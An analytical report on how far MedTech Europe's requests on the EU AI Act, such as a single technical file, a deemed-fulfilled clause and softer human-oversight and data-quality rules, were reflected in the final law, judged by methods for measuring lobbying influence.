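# MedTech Europe and the EU AI Act: which of its requests reached the final text

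## What did MedTech Europe ask for, and how can its success be judged?

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sorts AI systems by risk. Of the systems it permits, those it classes as high-risk carry the heaviest duties. Many medical products fall into that class, such as software that interprets brain scans. These products already had to comply with a strict EU law on medical devices, and from 2020 onwards their makers objected to having to comply with two laws at once. MedTech Europe, the Brussels trade association of the medical device and diagnostics industry, put that objection to the EU institutions in a series of papers between September 2020 and March 2024. Readers can compare those papers with the successive drafts of the Act to see which requests the final text matches, but it is harder to establish whether the association caused the match.

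### The association and its resources

MedTech Europe's members are national and multinational companies and national medtech associations. It took over the work of two older bodies, EDMA and Eucomed, on 1 January 2017, according to LobbyFacts' profile *MedTech Europe (MTE)*, which draws on the EU Transparency Register, a public register of lobbyists. MedTech Europe (2025) put the European industry at more than 930,000 employees and 38,000 companies, nine in ten of them small or medium-sized.

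How much MedTech Europe spent on lobbying over the AI Act is unknown. For 2017, three years before its first request on the law, LobbyFacts lists lobbying costs of €800,000 to €899,999 and ten lobbyists who together filled 2.5 full-time posts. The profile also lists 22 meetings with the European Commission. It includes "future legislation on artificial intelligence" among the association's interests, alongside topics such as customs procedures and electronic waste, but does not link spending or meetings to any particular issue.

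Its events are better evidence of access. Before the Commission proposed the Act, the association took part as an expert in healthcare workshops of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, according to MedTech Europe (2020). MedTech Europe's *AI in medical technologies* (2022) records a Brussels event that October with speakers from the EU institutions. Four members of the European Parliament (MEPs), one each from the liberal, Green, centre-right and Socialist groups, co-hosted a further event (MedTech Europe, 2023). One of them, Eva Maydell, was rapporteur on the Act in Parliament's industry committee. One session at the event covered how to assess AI devices under the two laws.

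Business in general had plenty of access to policymakers. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that corporate interests accounted for 66% of the meetings MEPs held on the Act in 2023 and 86% of those held by senior Commission officials. It focused on Big Tech, though, and does not give a separate figure for device makers.

### Where device law and the AI Act meet

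Two EU regulations of 2017 govern medical technology. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) covers devices from implants to software with a medical purpose. The In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR) covers tests on samples from the body, such as blood. Before selling a product, a manufacturer must show through a conformity assessment that the product is safe, performs as intended and brings a clinical benefit, and then attach the CE mark. The evidence goes into the technical documentation, which contains the risk management plan, the benefit-risk analysis, the test results and the clinical data.

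Manufacturers assess most low-risk products themselves, but for riskier ones they must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments. At the 2023 event, Geofrey De Visscher of the inspection company SGS said that assessing an AI device takes from nine months to several years, with an average of about 18 months. A second assessment under a second law could therefore delay a manufacturer considerably.

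The AI Act builds on this system. According to GMP Publishing, which draws on official guidance of June 2025, an AI system in a medical product is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. The AI must be the device itself or a safety component of it, and the device must need third-party conformity assessment. Most medical software needs assessment by a notified body, as MedTech Europe (2021) pointed out, so most AI devices qualify. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that the device keeps its class under the MDR or IVDR. A product in class IIa, the second lowest of the MDR's four classes, can therefore be "high-risk" under the Act. MedTech Europe complained repeatedly about this mismatch.

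The effect of high-risk status depends on which section of Annex I lists the law covering the product. The 2024 text lists the MDR and IVDR in Section A, along with the laws on toys and lifts, and products under these laws must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Section B lists the laws on aircraft, cars, trains and ships. Little of the Act applies directly to those products, and the EU is to write the AI requirements into each sector's own rules instead. Moving the MDR and IVDR to Section B would free device makers from most of the Act's direct requirements, but they would still face AI requirements under the device rules. MedTech Europe backed this move when the Commission later proposed it.

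### From proposal to law

The Commission published its proposal, the baseline for measuring later changes, on 21 April 2021 (Clifford Chance, *Proposal for a regulation laying down harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating position, or general approach, on 6 December 2022. Parliament voted on its own position on 14 June 2023. The trilogue, a closed negotiation between the three institutions, began that month and produced a political deal in December. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act appeared in the Official Journal in July.

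Some of the numbering changed between the drafts and the final Act. The list of product laws moved from Annex II to Annex I. The Council had removed the original Annex I, a list of AI techniques, when it narrowed the definition of AI. Title III, Chapters 2 and 3, which set out the duties for high-risk systems, became Chapter III, Sections 2 and 3. Articles 6, 8, 9, 10, 14 and 43 kept their numbers. The rules on notifying authorities moved from Article 30 to 28, on notified bodies from 33 to 31, on national authorities from 59 to 70, and on post-market monitoring from 61 to 72. Article 8(2a), which the association cited in March 2024, is now Article 8(2).

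### From exclusion to alignment

MedTech Europe made its earliest and largest request on 10 September 2020, in response to Commission options that ranged from no new law to binding rules. For its own sector, it preferred no new law, or guidance under the MDR and IVDR. If the EU did pass a horizontal law, meaning one that applies across all sectors, it wanted a text that "explicitly excludes medical technologies regulated by MDR or IVDR". It went through a list of risks and argued that device law already covered each one. It cited usability testing and clinical evaluation in response to concerns about "black box" systems. Another concern was that product law is written for static products while AI systems evolve, and here it cited the manufacturer's existing duty to assess how changes affect safety. The list did not include bias or discrimination, and on diversity MedTech Europe only referred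 readers to a November 2019 paper. This was a weakness because the Commission wanted the law to protect fundamental rights as well as safety.

The Commission's proposal kept medical devices in scope. In its August 2021 reply, *Feedback to the European Commission on the Artificial Intelligence Act*, MedTech Europe objected that the definition of AI was so broad that it could cover any medical device software. It also objected that one product might need two notified bodies and two technical files, though it acknowledged that the Commission did not intend this duplication. Excluding medical devices from the Act was not among the reply's main points.

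By December 2022, MedTech Europe was proposing specific legal wording. In its reaction to the general approach, it went through the text article by article and proposed a deemed-fulfilled clause, under which a high-risk duty in the AI Act would count as met to the extent that device law already addressed it. Manufacturers would then have had to meet only the remaining requirements. In an undated paper on the Commission's proposal, *Key messages on the proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules*, the association wrote that sound horizontal regulation could be "an opportunity to drive innovation", which was very different from its tone in 2020.

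MedTech Europe, the medical imaging association COCIR and 11 other health organisations signed the June 2023 requests, according to Citeline's *What Changes To The AI Act Would Benefit Medtech Most?*. In *Stakeholder joint statement on access to innovative healthcare* (2023), manufacturers, health professionals and patient groups backed Parliament's position, which by then contained a deemed-fulfilled clause.

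After the March 2024 vote, MedTech Europe's *Medical technology industry perspective on the final AI Act* (2024) discussed what the association still considered unclear, including how the Act applied to clinical trials. Under device law, a product in a clinical trial needs no CE mark, because the trial supplies the evidence for the mark. The Act did not specifically address such trials, so the association feared that a device might need a CE mark under the AI Act before its trial could start.

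| Date | Document | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2020 | MedTech Europe, response to the Commission's options | Exclude products under the MDR and IVDR; define "high risk" as narrowly as possible; leave guidance and enforcement to the device sector's own authorities and notified bodies |
| 6 August 2021 | MedTech Europe, response to the proposal | Narrow the AI definition; avoid double certification and a double technical file; align risk classes and terms with device law; give a clearer legal ground for processing personal data |
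| 7 December 2022 | MedTech Europe, reaction to the general approach | Add a deemed-fulfilled clause; let existing device authorities and notified bodies take on the AI work; separate AI from traditional software; define "risk" and "harm"; allow intermittent or retrospective human oversight; revise the rules on data and technical documentation; avoid a separate post-market monitoring template |
| 14 June 2023 | *Stakeholder joint statement on access to innovative healthcare* | Align the Act with device law, as Parliament proposed; refer to notified bodies explicitly; follow the OECD's definition of AI; define "risk"; drop the demand for error-free and complete data; balance human oversight; involve stakeholders in the new AI Board or Office |
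| 13 March 2024 | MedTech Europe, perspective on the final text | Issue guidelines early; confirm a single technical file and one assessment through existing notified bodies; align "substantial modification" and technical standards with device law; exempt devices in clinical investigations and performance studies |

The papers do not explain why the association moved from exclusion to alignment. A likely reason is that, once the proposal covered medical devices, exclusion meant persuading Parliament and Council to remove a whole sector, while alignment needed only amendments. The two requests differed less than their names suggest, because a broad deemed-fulfilled clause would have given device makers much of what exclusion promised. The older aim also persisted. MedTech Europe's *MedTech Monthly May 2026* (2026) sums up the later contest with "We fought for a single, coherent framework,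 and we did not get it."

### A test of influence

Political scientists have worked on the problem of cause for decades. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, reviewed the main methods. Preference attainment compares what a group wanted with what it got. In one version, which Dür credits to Schneider and Baltz, the researcher subtracts two distances:

influence = |group's ideal − starting position| − |group's ideal − final position|

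A positive result means the decision moved towards the group's position. Legal clauses can't be placed on a numerical scale, so for the AI Act the formula can only guide a judgement about direction. The formula also counts movement that someone else may have caused, so Dür thinks the method tends to overestimate the group's influence.

Process tracing follows the chain from a group's demand, through its access to decision-makers, to the decision itself. It tends to underestimate influence, because much lobbying happens behind closed doors and a researcher may take a missing document for a missing cause. Dür recommends combining methods. (He also discusses surveys that ask lobbyists and officials who had influence; these capture reputations.)

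The test for each of MedTech Europe's requests draws on both methods and has four questions: was the provision already in the baseline text, when did it enter the text, who else wanted it, and does its wording match the request?

The baseline matters because a group can easily take credit for something that was never in danger. At the October 2022 event, the Commission's view was that there should be only one conformity assessment. If the April 2021 proposal already provided for that, lobbying against the proposal cannot have produced it. Earlier lobbying might have, and Dür warns that researchers often miss influence on the agenda, so the workshops and the 2020 response remain possible sources of influence.

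Measured success also depends on the baseline. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of success differ depending on whether they account for a "reversion point", the situation that would hold if no new law passed. For device makers, that point was the MDR and IVDR alone, which was close to what MedTech Europe had asked for in 2020. Any duty added to those rules is a loss compared with that point, even if it was softened from the Commission's proposal and so counts as a gain compared with the proposal.

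Dates can show that a request did not cause a change. The Council's narrower definition of AI cannot be a response to a paper that MedTech Europe issued the day after the general approach, though it could be a response to the August 2021 complaint. Dates also show which institution made a change, and therefore whom a lobbyist would have had to persuade.

Other groups shared most of MedTech Europe's positions. In September 2022, MedTech Europe (2022) announced that it had joined other product industries in calling for the Act to fit existing safety law. Twelve associations signed *Industry calls on the EU legislators to respect NLF principles*, including those representing makers of furniture, garden machinery and weighing instruments. (The NLF is the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common template for product laws.) In February 2023, MedTech Europe and 13 other associations, including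 BusinessEurope, wrote to MEPs about overlap and the AI definition (MedTech Europe, 2023). Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, issued its own warning about market access, as Taylor (2022) reported in *Team-NB warns European AI Act will cause serious market access implications*. It is rarely possible to tell from the public record how much of a coalition's influence came from any one member.

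Comparing the wording of MedTech Europe's requests with the final text gives the clearest evidence of whether it succeeded, because a legislature can take up a theme but leave out the words that would give it legal force. MedTech Europe complained of this in March 2024, saying that the recitals (the Act's explanatory preamble) acknowledged the need for consistency with device law but that only some of this reached the binding articles. The December 2022 paper is the most useful for comparison because it proposes actual clauses.

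There is little reason to assume that an industry lobby wins. LSE EUROPP's *Contrary to popular opinion business actors are less successful than citizen groups* (2015) scored groups on a set of EU proposals and found that 65% of citizen groups won and 12% lost, a better record than that of business. A group that appears to have lost may still have had some influence by preventing something worse. MedTech Europe's published positions may also have asked for more than it expected to get.

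Counting requests would also be misleading. Dür gives the example of a group that succeeds on only 20% of its issues, but those are all the ones it cares about, and he would call that group quite influential. MedTech Europe cared most about how the Act would relate to the MDR and IVDR, which comes up in every paper from 2020 to 2024. A result on that issue should count for more than several results on definitions.

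## Did it win a single technical file and a single conformity assessment?

Under the final Act, a device maker compiles one technical file, goes through one conformity assessment and signs one declaration of conformity. MedTech Europe had wanted the first two and welcomed the third, but the Commission had already included all three in its April 2021 proposal, more than three months before the association replied to it. The negotiations added permission to include AI procedures in those that device law already requires. The 2026 amendment went against MedTech Europe on which notified bodies may assess AI devices.

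### The technical file

Article 11(2) requires a single technical file when a high-risk AI system is related to a product under a Section A law such as the MDR: "a single set of technical documentation shall be drawn up" (European Commission, *Article 11*, online edition of the Act). The file must contain everything the AI Act requires and everything device law requires. A manufacturer that kept two separate files would not comply.

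The April 2021 proposal contained the same rule under the same article number. It therefore already ruled out the problem MedTech Europe raised in its comments on the proposal that August, when it warned that one product might need two technical files.

Article 8(2) covers more than the technical file, but integration is optional. According to the European Commission's *Article 8*, manufacturers have "a choice of integrating, as appropriate, the necessary testing and reporting processes", along with information and documentation, into what device law already requires. A company could measure its AI's accuracy during the validation tests it already runs for the MDR. Integration saves repeated work, but the same paragraph makes the manufacturer responsible for full compliance with every law that applies to the product.

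This option was not in the April 2021 text, where Article 8(2) was a single sentence about taking the system's purpose and risk management into account. Parliament added a paragraph 2a with a deemed-fulfilled clause, and the trilogue produced the milder option to integrate, also numbered 2a. The change moved the text towards MedTech Europe's position, but not as far as the association had asked.

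In March 2024 MedTech Europe still wanted the Commission to state explicitly that manufacturers could use a single file for both laws. This is puzzling, since Article 11(2) already provided for one explicitly, and the association's paper does not cite that article. The association had a stronger complaint about the option to integrate, which it feared manufacturers would interpret differently. The words "as appropriate" do leave open how far a notified body must accept an integrated procedure.

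In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national device authorities, and the AI Board, which brings together member states under the AI Act, published joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, that answers part of this question. According to OpenRegulatory's summary, manufacturers may build the AI Act's controls into their existing quality system, technical file, assessment and post-market monitoring, provided that they still meet both sets of requirements in full. The guidance also covers risk and changes that a manufacturer plans in advance, according to *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act* (Al-Faruque, 2025). It is not binding, but a manufacturer can cite it to a notified body that insists on separate paperwork.

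The Commission must also publish guidelines on Article 8(2) by 1 August 2027, a year before the high-risk duties start for AI in medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which enacted the Digital Omnibus on AI, imposes this obligation.

### Quality management

A quality management system is a company's set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. Device makers already need one under the MDR and IVDR, and Article 17 of the AI Act requires one for high-risk AI. The April 2021 proposal did not say that a device maker could combine the two.

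Parliament and the Council both filled this gap. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a paper for the July 2023 trilogue, sets out the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position and the Council's position in three columns, with provisionally agreed wording in a fourth. Parliament wanted to let companies incorporate the AI procedures into an existing quality system. The Council put much the same permission in a separate paragraph. The draft agreement used Parliament's wording at that point, but the final Act has a separate paragraph, Article 17(3).

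MedTech Europe's December 2022 paper came a day too late to have prompted the Council's version, though earlier lobbying might have.

The Commission's April 2021 proposal treated banks more favourably than device makers. A bank that followed the EU's rules on internal governance would automatically have met the duty to have a quality management system. The Council extended this to other financial institutions, but excluded risk management, post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents. The Commission was therefore willing to count compliance with one law as compliance with another, at least for one sector and one duty. Device makers may combine their quality management systems, but they still have to show that the combined system meets Article 17.

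In March 2024, MedTech Europe asked for a quality certificate under the MDR or IVDR to count as evidence that the manufacturer also met the corresponding AI Act requirements. The 2026 amendment does not go that far. It requires notified bodies to assess the Article 17 quality management system as part of the device assessment. A manufacturer may still receive a single certificate, but only after the notified body has checked its AI procedures too.

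### The assessment and the declaration

Under Article 43(3), AI devices go through the assessment procedure in device law, and the notified body also checks the AI Act's high-risk requirements. This rule reads the same in the Commission, Parliament and Council columns of the Council of the European Union's table, and the negotiators left it unchanged. The 2024 Act, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), opens the paragraph in almost identical words. MedTech Europe's lobbying after April 2021 therefore can't explain the rule, though its 2020 response may have had some effect on the proposal.

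A single conformity assessment can still take on more requirements. The 2021 version of Article 43(3) already brought in several points from Annex VII, the AI Act's own assessment procedure, which give notified bodies access to training and test data and let them demand further tests. In 2026 the EU added review and continuing surveillance of the quality system. It calls the change to this part of the article a "technical correction", but the change gives notified bodies more to examine.

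The single declaration of conformity has a similar history. In this declaration, a manufacturer takes legal responsibility for its product's compliance. The proposal required one declaration covering every EU law that applies to the product. Parliament wanted to replace "shall" with "may", which would have made the single declaration optional. In July 2023 the negotiators had "shall" in square brackets, which marked wording they expected to revisit, and the word stayed in Article 47(3) of the final Act (Article 48 in the drafts).

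Parliament also wanted certificates to last at most four years, instead of the five the Commission had proposed. The draft agreement kept the five-year limit for AI in regulated products and applied the four-year limit only to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics. The five-year limit suited device makers, whose MDR certificates also last up to five years.

### Which bodies may assess AI devices

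A single procedure is of little use if no notified body is entitled to carry it out. Each member state has a notifying authority, which designates and supervises notified bodies. In December 2022 MedTech Europe asked that the authorities doing this under the MDR and IVDR be able to do it under the AI Act too. It also feared that Article 43(3) would require device notified bodies to be assessed and notified again, with another review of their competence. But it wrote in the same paper that device bodies with enough resources and expertise "can be designated" under the Act, so it accepted some form of designation and objected mainly to repeating the work. Its main worry was that a device might face two parallel assessments, one for the AI and one for everything else.

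The 2021 wording let a notified body for medical devices check the AI requirements without a separate AI Act designation, as long as its notification under device law had included a review of three conditions, covering its independence, its integrity and competence, and its in-house expertise. The 2024 Act added a fourth, which bars the body and its staff from involvement in designing or selling high-risk AI.

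The 2026 amendment keeps this route open, but only temporarily. Device notified bodies must now apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, a second designation process that MedTech Europe had hoped to avoid.

The amendment is also unclear about what happens after that date. According to one recital, the device bodies can assess AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article only sets a deadline for them to apply for designation. If the recital is right, bodies still waiting for designation would lose this power about six months before manufacturers need them, because high-risk duties for AI devices start on 2 August 2028.

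Some changes make the second designation easier. A body will be able to submit a single application and go through one review for both laws. The authority that handles device law will normally handle this application too, which largely meets MedTech Europe's request on authorities. But the single application is available only where the product law provides for one. When the Commission proposed the change, BSI, a notified body, pointed out that the MDR has no such option, because Article 38(2) limits applications to assessment activities under the MDR. Until the EU changes device law, the bodies that assess medical devices may benefit little from this reform.

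In March 2024 MedTech Europe also asked to keep two features of the existing system:

- **Identification numbers.** Each notified body has a number that appears beside the CE mark, and the association wanted the same number to serve under both laws. Article 35 already provided for a single number, even for a body notified under several EU laws, and the April 2021 proposal had contained that rule as well.
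- **Technology codes.** Codes define which products and technologies a notified body is competent to assess, and the association wanted to keep using those from device law. The EU refused. The new Annex XIV creates separate AI codes, some for the product law concerned and others for the technology, such as AI that processes text or images.

Designation of notified bodies has been slow. In the 2026 amendment, the European Union cited member states' delays in setting up their assessment systems as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some countries were behind in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies.

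After the political agreement of May 2026, Team-NB expected that designation procedures might start in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the devices. At the 18-month average that De Visscher gave in 2023, an assessment that began in early 2027 would finish around August 2028, even if designation took no time. The temporary route lets device bodies that meet the conditions begin earlier. But a body designated under the MDR before the AI Act existed may struggle to show that the designation review covered its expertise in AI.

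### An example: software that finds lung nodules

Suppose a company makes software that marks possible lung nodules on CT scans for a radiologist to check. Because the software informs a diagnosis, it falls into class IIa or higher under the MDR and must be assessed by a notified body. This also makes it a high-risk AI system under the AI Act.

The company compiles one technical file, which already holds the evidence that the MDR requires, including clinical evidence that the software helps doctors find nodules. Under the AI Act, the company must add where the training scans came from, who marked the nodules on them and whether the patients resembled those the software will be used on. It must look for bias, for instance whether the software misses more nodules in women than in men. It must also explain how the software records its own operation and how a radiologist can override it.

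Some testing can serve both laws. A study on scans from several hospitals could provide clinical evidence for the MDR and accuracy figures for the AI Act, if the company plans it for both. But a study that reports only an overall detection rate might meet the MDR's clinical requirements without showing whether the system is biased.

The company then applies to one notified body, which reviews the quality system and the file under the MDR procedure. A body designated under the AI Act will need the codes for products under the MDR (AIP 0111) and for AI that processes images and video (AIH 0204). It can ask for the training scans and run its own tests. If other methods fail, it can also demand access to the trained model. If the training data are inadequate, the company has to retrain the model before it applies again. The MDR has no direct equivalent of this rule.

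After the assessment, the company signs one declaration that names both laws and puts one CE mark on the product. Any later substantial change to the software requires a new assessment. For software that keeps learning after sale, changes that the company described in the original file do not count as substantial. The Council of the European Union had deleted this paragraph from its own version, but its table shows the paragraph restored in the draft agreement of July 2023.

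For this company, the AI Act mostly means more evidence and a longer review within a procedure it already knows. How much of a burden this is depends heavily on whether the company's notified body obtains the AI designation in time.

### Verdict on each provision

After April 2021, only Articles 8(2) and 17(3) changed in the direction MedTech Europe wanted, so they are the only provisions here that could be evidence that it influenced Parliament or the Council.

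| Provision | In the April 2021 proposal? | Later changes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11(2): single technical file | Yes | None of substance | Met, but no gain on the proposal |
| Article 8(2): option to integrate testing and documentation | No | Added in the trilogue | Partly met; weaker than a deemed-fulfilled clause |
| Article 17(3): AI procedures within the device quality system | No | Parliament and Council each proposed it | Partly met; a device certificate alone is not enough |
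| Article 43(3): one assessment under device law | Yes | Review of the quality system added in 2026 | Met, but no gain on the proposal |
| Article 43(3): no second designation for device notified bodies | Yes, if device law had covered the AI conditions | Duty to apply by 28 January 2028 added in 2026 | Refused |
| Article 47(3): single declaration of conformity | Yes | Parliament's attempt to make it optional failed | Met, but no gain on the proposal |

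## Which other requests changed the text, and which were refused?

MedTech Europe had more success on the content of the high-risk duties than on procedure. Between the April 2021 proposal and the final Act, the rules on human oversight, data quality, definitions and standards all moved closer to what it had requested. It lost on the larger question of whether device makers must meet the AI Act's duties where device law already covers the same matters. Parliament adopted a clause, in almost the association's own words, that would have deemed those duties fulfilled in such cases, but gave it up in the trilogue.

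### Human oversight

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system and intervene when something goes wrong. The Commission's proposal required a stop button "or a similar procedure". In medicine, an abrupt stop could do more harm than letting the system run, for example if it controls an insulin pump while the patient sleeps and nobody is watching. MedTech Europe warned in its key messages that excessive intervention could cause some devices to malfunction.

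Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee addressed the problem in its amendments of 5 September 2022, which would make oversight depend on a system's risk and level of automation. Two weeks later, MedTech Europe (2022) backed these provisions and welcomed the committee's view that human intervention can sometimes make a device work less well. MedTech Europe and COCIR both considered the amendments a step in the right direction, according to Citeline's *Industry Welcomes Changes To EU AI Act, But Fears Of Overlap Remain*.

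The Council kept the plain stop button in its general approach that December. The next day MedTech Europe objected that intervention should apply only where it is safe, so that the system comes to a "safe stop". Parliament's position of June 2023 required a halt "in a safe state" and made an exception where human interference would increase the risks or impair performance. A table that the Council circulated in November 2023 shows that the negotiators kept the safe state and dropped the exception. They also made oversight measures "commensurate to the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The final Act includes both the safe state and the requirement for commensurate oversight, and MedTech Europe praised the new approach to oversight in March 2024.

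MedTech Europe asked for the phrase "during the period in which the AI system is in use" to be removed, but all three institutions kept it. The association had complained that the phrase could mean either the device's lifetime or each moment of actual use, and it wanted the Act to allow intermittent or retrospective oversight. The maker of the insulin pump can argue that a doctor's weekly review of the records is commensurate with the risk, but the Act does not confirm this.

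Neither MedTech Europe's 2020 response nor the published summary of its August 2021 reply asked for changes to human oversight, so its public requests on the subject came after the committee's amendments, although private contacts may have come earlier. In June 2023 the *Stakeholder joint statement on access to innovative healthcare*, from health professionals and patient groups, also supported the committee's approach.

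### Data quality and personal data

The Commission wanted training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Hospital records rarely meet that standard. MedTech Europe also objected that manufacturers have to test a system on poor data, or introduce errors deliberately, to find out whether it is robust.

The final Article 10(3) requires data to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" and in view of the system's intended purpose. The phrase "to the best extent possible" came from the Council's general approach, a day before MedTech Europe's paper. The June 2023 joint statement still called the demand for error-free data "neither practicable nor desirable", although the Council had already softened it and Parliament adopted its own softer version the same day. The request was largely met, but the published papers from December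 2022 onwards cannot explain the Council's change, which came before them.

The rules on bias became stricter. The Commission had asked only for an examination of possible biases, while the final Act also requires measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. BVMed, the German medical technology association, had warned against impossible demands on bias, arguing that a biased device should not be ruled out from the start if it reliably detects heart attacks or Alzheimer's disease.

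In its August 2021 reply, MedTech Europe also asked for a clearer legal ground for processing personal data. Article 10(5) let providers process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but according to a recital, the Act provided no legal ground for processing. BVMed proposed adding "unless otherwise provided" to that recital, and the final version contains a very similar qualification. This removed the contradiction but did not give MedTech Europe the general legal ground it wanted, because the permission still covers only detecting and correcting bias.

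### Definitions and standards

The Commission defined AI as software developed with any technique on a list that included statistical approaches and search methods. BVMed pointed out that pocket calculators and spreadsheets use such techniques too. Its medical example was software that measures a patient's pulse, compares it with a limit and gives a warning. COCIR objected in *Impact of proposed AIA on patients, clinicians, and medical device industry* that even the fever alert on a digital thermometer would count as high-risk.

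The Council narrowed the definition to systems that use machine learning or "logic- and knowledge based approaches". MedTech Europe acknowledged the improvement but still could not tell how the definition separated AI from traditional software. Parliament followed the OECD's definition more closely and named no techniques. In the final Article 3(1), an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A recital adds that the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. The pulse monitor with a fixed limit would probably fall outside the definition.

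The final Act also dropped a power for the Commission to specify which techniques count as AI. MedTech Europe had feared that this power could be used to widen the law after its adoption. The association largely got the definition it wanted, but so did BusinessEurope and the other industry groups that had complained about the definition.

The definition of "risk" is a closer match. Neither the Commission nor the Council had defined the term. MedTech Europe asked for a definition in December 2022, and six months later Parliament proposed "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity". The final Act keeps Parliament's definition, which is almost identical to the one in the MDR. The dates are consistent with influence, but Parliament could have taken this standard phrase from existing product law without lobbying.

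MedTech Europe also asked for a definition of "harm", but the Act does not define it. A recital mentions physical, psychological, societal and economic harm but gives no scale of severity. Device makers, who are used to rating injuries, now also have to consider harm to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, without a common way of measuring it.

Harmonised standards are technical specifications that a manufacturer can follow to show compliance. BVMed feared a "jungle" of general AI standards and device standards, and wanted standards under Article 40 to take existing device requirements into account. The Commission's proposal had no rule on this. The final Article 40 requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies for consistency with the standards of sectors covered by existing product law. MedTech Europe welcomed the change in March 2024 but still worried that a new AI standard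 on risk management might conflict with the one device makers already use. The Act can't prevent such a conflict, because it controls what the Commission requests and the standards bodies write the standards.

The joint statement also asked for a regular role for stakeholders alongside the new AI Board. The Legal Affairs Committee had supported the same idea in September 2022. The final Act created an advisory forum with members from industry, civil society and academia.

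### Exclusion and the high-risk class

None of the three institutions accepted MedTech Europe's 2020 request to exclude medical technologies. MedTech Europe had warned that patients would otherwise wait longer for new devices. Others wanted more regulation. In June 2020, for example, the French medical publisher Prescrire called for a specific framework for AI and independent assessment of its benefits and risks (*White paper on artificial intelligence*, 2020).

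The request for a narrow high-risk class also failed. BVMed had proposed classifying AI by its use, with lighter rules for software that gives a doctor one more piece of information than for a robot operating on its own. The negotiators created a similar exemption in Article 6(3), but only for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education. Those systems are not high-risk if, for example, they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment, as long as they pose no significant risk. Devices that need a notified body remained high-risk, however small the AI's role in the doctor's decision.

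MedTech Europe also wanted a shorter list of required technical documentation, because it considered some of the information in Annex IV irrelevant to an assessor. The final list is longer than the Commission's and adds cybersecurity measures and an explanation of the chosen performance metrics.

### Clinical studies and post-market monitoring

In March 2024 MedTech Europe asked for an exemption for devices in clinical investigations and for diagnostic tests in performance studies, the IVDR equivalent. It feared that these products might need a CE mark before their trials, and this fear had some basis. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 permits real-world testing without a CE mark, but in the 2024 text its procedure applied only to uses listed in Annex III.

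MedTech Europe published its request on clinical trials on the day Parliament approved the final text, too late to change the Act. Parliament had proposed in June 2023 to leave real-world testing out of the research exemption. Neither MedTech Europe's December 2022 paper nor the joint statement raised the problem of clinical trials.

The 2025 guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board treats clinical investigations and performance studies as real-world testing under the AI Act, according to the law firm King & Spalding. But Mondaq's *EU new guidance on the interplay between medical device regulations* says the Act adds no new requirements for these studies, which "remain governed exclusively by the MDR and IVDR". On that reading, a manufacturer can run a trial under device law without an AI Act CE mark. It must still validate the system's accuracy and robustness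 and, as King & Spalding note, check that the device does not infringe fundamental rights. The guidance comes close to what MedTech Europe wanted, but it isn't binding.

MedTech Europe partly succeeded on post-market monitoring, the collection of data on a product after sale. It feared that the Commission would impose a separate template for the monitoring plan. The 2024 Act kept the template, but Article 72(4) lets device makers build the required elements into their existing plan if this gives equivalent protection. The gain was small because the April 2021 proposal had already provided for this kind of integration.

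BVMed also complained that authorities would police the same device under two sets of procedures. Article 74(4) largely resolves this by having authorities use device law's procedures instead of the Act's where the two are equivalent and have the same objective. Lawmakers accepted equivalence for the authorities' procedures, but not for manufacturers' duties.

### The deemed-fulfilled clause

MedTech Europe's December 2022 wording and the clause Parliament adopted in June 2023 list the same parts of the Act in the same order, and both use the phrase "shall be deemed to be fulfilled" for the duties. The match is too close to be a coincidence, and it is the closest between any of the association's requests and an institution's text.

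| | MedTech Europe, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Trilogue text, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | "To the extent that" device law addresses a duty | "As long as" device law addresses a duty and includes the AI component | Both laws apply to the product |
| Effect | The duty counts as met | The duty counts as met | The manufacturer must comply with both laws but may combine tests and documents |
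| Duties missing from device law | Still apply under the AI Act, by implication | To be incorporated into device law | Apply under the AI Act |

It is less clear who wrote the clause first. Members of Parliament's two lead committees had tabled more than 3,000 amendments in June 2022, six months before MedTech Europe's paper. The association may have repeated wording from one of these, or both texts may have come from another lobby group. The Legal Affairs Committee's September 2022 opinion is a less likely source, because MedTech Europe, in welcoming it, complained that the overlap with device law remained. COCIR had asked that only AI Act requirements that "close gaps" in device law apply to devices, which would have had a similar effect.

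The difference between the two versions matters for risk management, for example. Device makers already have to control risks to health and safety, but the AI Act also covers risks to fundamental rights. Under MedTech Europe's wording, complying with device law would satisfy the health and safety part of the duty, and the manufacturer would still have to meet the rest. Parliament's "as long as" is less precise and could mean that the whole duty counts as met or that none of it does. Parliament also wanted the missing requirements written into device law, but it did not make clear whether manufacturers had to follow them in the meantime.

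Neither version specified who would decide whether device law "addressed" a duty. A manufacturer and its notified body might disagree about every article, and two notified bodies might reach different conclusions. The clause would have saved work where the overlap was obvious but could have created some of the legal uncertainty that MedTech Europe was trying to avoid.

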